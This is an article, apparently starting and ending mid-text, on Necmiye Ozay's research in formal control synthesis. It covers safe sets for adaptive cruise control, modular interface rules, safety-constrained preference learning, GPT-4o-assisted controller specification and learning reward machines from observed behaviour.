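In the second round, a car with a closing speed of 3 needs a gap of at least 5 now, because after the next step its closing speed will be 2 and its gap must be at least 2. By the third round, the gap required at a closing speed of 2 has risen to 3, so the car needs a gap of 6. A fourth round changes nothing, so the elimination stops.

The result depends on what the model assumes about the car in front. If that car can also brake, it can add up to 0.5 to the closing speed at each step, so full braking by the car behind may cut the closing speed by as little as 0.5 per step. The smallest safe gap at a closing speed of 3 then rises from 6 to 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 10.5.

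Finding such a set shows that a safe input always exists, without requiring the engineer to choose a particular controller. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, and treats control invariance as a more general property than the safety of any one controller.

### Adaptive cruise control

At Michigan, Ozay joined a National Science Foundation project with Jessy Grizzle and Huei Peng of Michigan, Aaron Ames, then at Georgia Tech, and Paulo Tabuada of the University of California, Los Angeles. *Correct-by-Design Control Software Synthesis for Highly Dynamic Systems*, by Grizzle, Ames and colleagues, describes the project's focus as machines for which milliseconds separate safe behaviour from catastrophe. *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control* (Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues, 2016), whose co-authors included Ozay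 and these four, applied both the grid and the controlled invariant set to adaptive cruise control.

They took the specification from an international standard for adaptive cruise control. *Time headway* is the gap divided by the car's own speed. The desired speed was 25 metres per second and the desired headway 1.4 seconds, so the controller regulates speed when the gap is 35 metres or more and headway when it is smaller. In headway mode, the headway must never fall below 1 second. At all times the force at the wheels must stay within comfortable limits, which allow braking at up to 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity. For each mode there is also a target, which the specification expresses as

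□M → ◇□G

where M means that the car is in that mode and G that it is within the target. In words, if the car stays in the mode forever, it eventually reaches the target and remains there. Nothing follows if the car keeps changing modes, and the standard does not cover that case either.

Writing the formula exposed an ambiguity in the standard. To "maintain" a headway of 1.4 seconds could mean never having less, or staying close to 1.4 seconds so that other drivers do not cut in. The researchers synthesised a controller for each reading and found that the two permitted different throttle and brake commands, though neither was more restrictive in every situation.

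The model has three continuous quantities: the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. For the invariant-set approach, the researchers replaced the formula for air resistance, which contains the square of the speed, with a linear one. They gave up part of the available acceleration to cover the difference between the formulas, so a guarantee for the linear model also holds for the original. Because the model is linear, the sets have flat faces and a computer can describe them with linear inequalities. The computation took 1 minute and 50 seconds.

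For the finite abstraction they used PESSOA, an existing toolbox, with a grid spacing of 0.5 for each quantity, which gives about 1.2 million grid points. Building the abstraction took 70 hours and solving the game took another 18, on the same type of desktop computer. Adding a fourth quantity with 40 grid values would raise the number of points to about 48 million.

The invariant-set method is faster by these times, but Nilsson and colleagues point out that its repeated elimination may never stop on a continuous system, whereas it always stops on a finite one. PESSOA also accepts nonlinear models and requirements of any shape, while the invariant-set method has difficulty with non-convex sets. Both methods do most of their computing before the car is on the road. A small onboard computer ran both controllers 100 times a second on radio-controlled model cars.

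The main tests used CarSim, a commercial vehicle simulator whose model of the car has more than 30 continuous quantities, compared with three in the simple model. In the test scenario, a slow car leaves the lane and another cuts in 30 metres ahead and brakes. Both controllers kept within all the limits, and the detailed simulation stayed close to the simple model. The proof does not cover CarSim's model, so these results are useful evidence that the simple model is good enough, though they come from only one scenario.

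The guarantee also depends on how other people drive. In the original model, the car in front never exceeds 20 metres per second and never brakes harder than 0.97 metres per second squared, which is gentle. When the researchers raised these limits to 35 metres per second and 3 metres per second squared, the set of safe states shrank. Drivers in an emergency brake much harder than that. If a slow car cuts in just ahead of a fast one, no controller can prevent a collision.

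Nilsson and colleagues reply that their assumptions cover a wide variety of driving and that engineers can recompute the controller under stricter ones. They also argue that, with a proof, engineers no longer have to test whether the software meets its specification and can concentrate on whether the model and the specification are right. Because the algorithm computes the safe set explicitly, the car can detect when it has left the set and hand over to emergency braking. This is a good answer for a comfort feature backed by a separate emergency system, but it leaves the hardest cases to that system. Nilsson and colleagues also ignored sensor noise and delays, for which they refer to Liu and Ozay's work on margins.

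The researchers also used the safe set to supervise a controller not designed to be safe. The supervisor lets the existing controller act unless its command would be unsafe, and then substitutes the nearest safe command. They tried this on a crude controller that broke both the force limit and the minimum headway when it ran alone. With supervision, it stayed within both limits and regained control once the danger had passed. An engineer can therefore add a safety guarantee to software without knowing how it works.

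The team planned to add lane keeping next. Xiangru Xu, Grizzle and colleagues did so in the 2016 paper *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, but Ozay was not an author. Ozay applied the idea of a safe set to other vehicles. With Ilya Kolmanovsky and Anouck Girard, aerospace engineers at Michigan, she computed the limits within which a heavy truck can turn sharply without rolling over, as the Automotive Research Center reported. Drivers usually learn such limits by trial and error, which is too dangerous in a truck that may overturn. In work with Toyota, she applied the same kind of supervision to a human driver, with software that takes over only when the driver attempts something unsafe, such as changing lanes with a car in the blind spot.

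## The Michigan research group and its present work

### Modular design

The model behind the 2016 cruise controllers had three continuous quantities, but a whole car has far more. To deal with this larger scale, Ozay's CAREER project, which ran from February 2016 to January 2021, divided a machine into subsystems and synthesised a controller for each. The long-term aim, according to CPS-VO's *CAREER* page, was a "plug and play" framework in which an engineer could replace or upgrade one subsystem without losing the guarantee for the whole machine.

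The plan was to split both the logical requirements and the continuous quantities among the subsystems. The subsystems still affect each other. For example, a steering controller must work at whatever speed the cruise controller sets. The project describes these effects with *interface rules*. Each rule pairs an assumption about the rest of the machine with a guarantee about the subsystem that holds if the assumption does.

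Suppose the steering controller can keep a car in its lane without turning the front wheels more than five degrees, as long as the speed never exceeds 30 metres per second. Suppose also that the cruise controller can keep the speed within that limit as long as the wheels never turn more than five degrees. An engineer can then synthesise the two controllers separately. Each guarantee depends on the other, but the argument is not circular because both conditions hold when the car sets off, and if both have held so far, each controller maintains its own condition for one more step.

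A stricter rule restricts one controller but allows more designs for the other. With a speed limit of 25, for example, more steering controllers would qualify, but the cruise controller would have less freedom. The project aimed to order the rules by strictness and tune their complexity, so that engineers could weigh modularity against performance. Some performance is always at risk because each controller must handle anything the rule allows the other to do, even behavior that would never occur in practice.

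In another of her National Science Foundation projects, on "lifted hybridization", Ozay is looking for a new way to represent cyber-physical systems. The project covers control design and checks on performance while a system is running, according to CPS-VO.

### Students and collaborators

Glen Chou finished his doctorate at Michigan in 2022, supervised jointly by Ozay and the roboticist Dmitry Berenson. According to Chou's CV, he then spent two years as a postdoctoral associate at MIT with Russ Tedrake. Since November 2024 he has had a joint affiliation in cybersecurity and privacy and in aerospace engineering. With Ozay and Berenson, he worked on learning temporal logic formulas from task demonstrations, including suboptimal ones.

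Chou was also one of three equal first authors of a 2018 paper with Ozay that used control synthesis to generate *corner cases*, the rare and difficult situations in which a self-driving car is most likely to fail. A 2021 follow-up extended the work to cars that use machine learning to interpret sensor data. The University of Michigan still lists the 2018 paper among Ozay's representative recent publications.

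Several colleagues appear on that list repeatedly. With Samet Oymak and Laura Balzano, Ozay studied Markov jump systems, which switch between modes at random with fixed probabilities. In their 2022 papers, they examined how much data a controller needs when the model is unknown, and how much performance it loses while learning. Ozay and Oymak also studied whether transformers, the neural networks behind language models, can learn to estimate the state of an unknown system from noisy measurements. With Johanna Mathieu, she worked on controlling large numbers of heating and cooling devices without overloading the electricity network.

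Stéphane Lafortune works with Ozay on privacy. With Andrew Wintenberg, they combined control with obfuscation, which alters what an eavesdropper can observe to prevent them from working out a secret.

In 2021, four American universities began a larger collaboration to combine control theory with machine learning, funded with $7.5 million over five years. It was led by Northeastern, where Ozay had taken her doctorate. Her group's share was $900,000, according to Michigan Engineering's *$7.5M MURI to make dynamic AI smarter and safer* (2021). The group's tasks included reverse-engineering neural networks and working out when machine learning is a better choice than control methods, and when it is not. The project is almost certainly CLEVR-AI, the naval research grant that Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay acknowledge in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), since that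 grant's number dates from 2021.

In a talk at Michigan when she was Chen-Luan professor, Ozay explained why learning to stabilise even a linear system can take a great deal of data. In her abstract, in University of Michigan ECE's *Control Seminar*, she concedes that the results "might seem negative" but suggests that they can inspire new research.

The 2025 student paper award is harder to trace to a paper. Ozay's University of Michigan profile lists it as an Outstanding Student Paper Award from the Conference on Decision and Control. The conference's *Best* Student Paper Award that year went to two authors from Caltech, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society, so hers is a different prize. It is most likely one of the Outstanding Student Paper Prizes given by the society's technical committees. *Nomination of IEEE CSS TC DES Outstanding Student Paper Prize* (2026) states that these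 go to papers from the previous year's conferences, so a prize dated 2025 may be for a 2024 paper.

### Learning what people prefer

Correct-by-construction synthesis needs a specification, and much of the group's recent work is about how to obtain one. For example, a passenger may want a car to drive more gently than the safety rules require. An algorithm can learn this preference from the passenger's choices between pairs of drives. Most such methods assume that people prefer safe behaviour, but a passenger who cannot judge a safe gap between cars may well choose the dangerous drive.

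Ruya Karagulle of Michigan, Ozay and three researchers at Toyota Research Institute addressed this in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay then improved the learning step in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025).

Both papers use a form of temporal logic that gives each drive a score, which is positive if the drive meets the specification and negative if it violates it. For requirements joined by "and", the score is the lowest of the individual scores, and for "or" it is the highest. Similarly, "always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" takes the highest. The weighted version multiplies each individual score by a positive number, and the algorithm learns these weights from the passenger's choices.

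For example, suppose the gap must be at least 20 metres and the speed at least 20 metres per second. Drive A has a smallest gap of 24 metres and a lowest speed of 21 metres per second, so its margins are 4 metres and 1 metre per second.

| Drive | Gap margin | Speed margin | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
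| C | −1 | 5 | −1 | −1 |

If a passenger prefers A to B, contrary to the ranking under equal weights, the algorithm can match that preference by changing the weights to 1 and 4. If the passenger prefers C, the unsafe drive, no weights can match that preference, because multiplying a negative score by a positive weight leaves it negative. The algorithm therefore guarantees that the unsafe drive ranks below the safe ones, whatever the passenger chooses.

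Finding the best weights is difficult because weights multiply each other when one requirement sits inside another. The earlier work tried weights at random or improved them step by step, but neither method was guaranteed to find the weights that satisfy the most preferences. Karagulle and colleagues take logarithms to turn the products into sums, which gives a mixed-integer linear program, the type of problem Harirchi and Ozay used for fault detection.

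Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the method first removes the parts of the formula that cannot affect the score. For example, if a robot has to visit A or B and it visited A, its score for B may be negative. The "or" takes the higher score, so the method deletes the score for B. When a whole drive has a negative score, the method deletes the positive parts instead and works with absolute values.

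The paper proves that the deletions leave every score unchanged, and that the logarithms do not change which weights are best. The second proof relies on logarithms preserving order, which is enough for comparisons and rankings. The proof is less convincing for learning from demonstrations, where the goal is to maximise a sum of scores. Scores of 1 and 9 have a larger sum than scores of 4 and 4, but their logarithms have a smaller sum. Keeping the original sum would avoid this but would make the problem nonlinear again. Both of the paper's experiments use comparisons or rankings, so this weakness does not affect them.

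In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to visit one of two regions within ten seconds and reach a third in the next ten, while avoiding an unsafe square. The researchers made five pairs of trajectories and three sets of preferences: an original set, a copy with one answer reversed and a copy with all five reversed. The weights learned from each set led to a different route. This shows that the method responds to small changes in preferences, but not that real users would like the routes.

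The second experiment used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula's five parts covered starting position, laps completed, lap times, pit stops and the gap to the car ahead. The algorithm learned the weights from the results of 2021, 2022 and 2024, and used data from the 2025 race to rank its drivers. Accuracy is the share of pairs of drivers that it put in the right order. The comparison method took the best of 10,000 random sets of weights, and its figures are averages over 1,000 repetitions.

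| Cars included | Random weights, earlier races | New method, earlier races | Random weights, 2025 | New method, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without non-starters and retirements | 86.7% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| All | 81.2% | 85.3% | 78.8% | 85.3% |

The new method clearly fits the earlier races better. Its advantage on the new race is doubtful, since it did slightly worse in one case and in the other led by less than the random method's standard deviation of 10.4 points. The solver was also limited to four hours, so these weights may not be the best possible.

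The choice of formula mattered more. When the researchers left out lap times and included all the cars, accuracy was 90.2% on the earlier races but only 64.7% on the 2025 race, because the algorithm had fitted the weights to peculiarities of the earlier races. Someone who knows the subject still has to write a good formula. Karagulle and colleagues propose that language models could help by translating descriptions in ordinary language into logic.

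### Specifications in plain English

Ozay had already tried something similar with Amir Bayat and Raphaël Jungers of UCLouvain in Belgium and Alessandro Abate of Oxford. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets a user describe a control problem in English. The user describes a room, its obstacles and the target that a bicycle-like vehicle must reach without touching them. Dionysos, an open-source synthesis tool, then builds a finite abstraction and computes a controller from it.

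The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, does only the translation. One copy of it reads the description and writes the coordinates as code for Dionysos. A second copy compares the code with the description and lists any mistakes, such as an obstacle whose edge should be at 6 but is at 6.5. The first copy gets at most two attempts, after which the system stops and tells the user. The researchers kept the limit low because in longer exchanges the first copy sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid enough for the second copy to accept.

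They tested 20 rooms, each described in three ways, for a total of 60 descriptions. When GPT-4o tried to solve the control problem by itself, it succeeded on 7, and one of its illustrated routes went through obstacles. With GPT-4o translating and Dionysos computing the controller, the number rose to 34, and adding the checker raised it to 39. The wording still mattered, as the full system solved 16 of the 20 rooms from at least one description but only 10 from all three.

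Dionysos provides a controller that is proved correct for the room described in the code, so the guarantee doesn't cover translation errors such as an obstacle in the wrong place. The checker stopped most of the faulty code, but a few errors got through, and Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that the method as a whole lacks formal guarantees. The success rates are out of date because GPT-4o is now an old model. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but its translation would still need checking, because an English description has no exact meaning on which to base a proof.

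### Inferring a task from behaviour

A robot can also learn a task by watching an expert do it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out which rewards would make the expert's behaviour the best choice. Standard methods assume that the reward depends only on the present situation, but this assumption fails for tasks with several stages. A guard who patrols rooms A, B, C and D in order may turn left in a hallway one time and right another, depending on which room comes next.

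In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) describe such tasks with a *reward machine*, a diagram with a finite number of nodes, one for each stage of the task. Entering a room can move the machine to another node and earn a reward. The observer knows which room each location belongs to and how likely the guard is to take each action there after any sequence of rooms up to a certain length, but cannot see the nodes or the rewards.

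The method compares pairs of sequences. If the guard behaves differently in the same place after "A" and after "A, B", the two sequences must lead to different nodes, since only the stage can explain the difference. Each such pair becomes a logical constraint. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a list of constraints, tries to build a machine with one node, then two, and so on until it succeeds. A further step finds rewards that fit.

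Longer sequences could always reveal a new difference, so the observer needs to know when to stop. The paper proves that sequences of length S × u² are enough, where S is the number of locations and u is the largest number of nodes the machine could have. The proof runs the true machine and the learned one side by side. The location and the two current nodes can form at most S × u² combinations, so a longer sequence must repeat one. Cutting out the loop between the repeats leaves the final combination unchanged, so any conflict between long sequences also appears between short ones.

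For a patrol with 16 locations and four nodes, the bound is 256 steps, but six steps were enough in the experiment. The solver found six machines, which differed only in the names of their nodes. Adding a hallway between the rooms raised the length to nine steps because the guard then took longer to complete the stages. These figures come from the first version of *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*. The published version also covers the case where a limited set of demonstrations replaces exact probabilities, and adds tests on a robotic arm and on data from experiments with mice.

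The theorem guarantees a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one, but it may be a different machine. In one test, a robot had to stack blocks in configuration *a* and then *b* without passing through a forbidden configuration *d*. In the true machine, passing through *d* earned a small reward and then nothing more. But once the robot had either finished the task or broken the rule, it moved at random, so the two outcomes looked the same to an observer. With up to four nodes allowed, the solver found more than 1,000 machines consistent with the behaviour. The smallest had three nodes, one fewer than the true machine. This is a serious limit for safety, because a prohibition may not affect the behaviour that the method compares.

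In the 2026 paper by Shehab and colleagues, the observer no longer knows which locations count as room A or room B and has to work out the rooms and the machine together. The same bound on the length still holds. The difficulty is the amount of data, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. For a patrol on a grid of 16 cells, sequences of up to nine steps gave about 414 million pairs with different behaviour, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes.

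The researchers therefore let the algorithm choose its queries. It starts with short sequences, collects candidate machines that fit them and looks for a pair of longer sequences that splits those machines roughly in half, so the answer can eliminate about half of them. The algorithm then needed about 292,000 pairs and 0.15 gigabytes, and the average running time fell from about two hours to one. Using samples of 200 candidates, it found the right solution by a sequence length of 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. Randomly chosen queries still left 378 candidates on average.

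Shehab and colleagues prove the bound, but their evidence that choosing the questions helps comes from two tasks in small grid worlds. The algorithm also needs the exact probabilities of the expert's actions, which nobody has for a real robot or driver. The researchers call the work a "foundational step" and suggest estimating the probabilities from recordings, as the 2025 paper did when the rooms were known.
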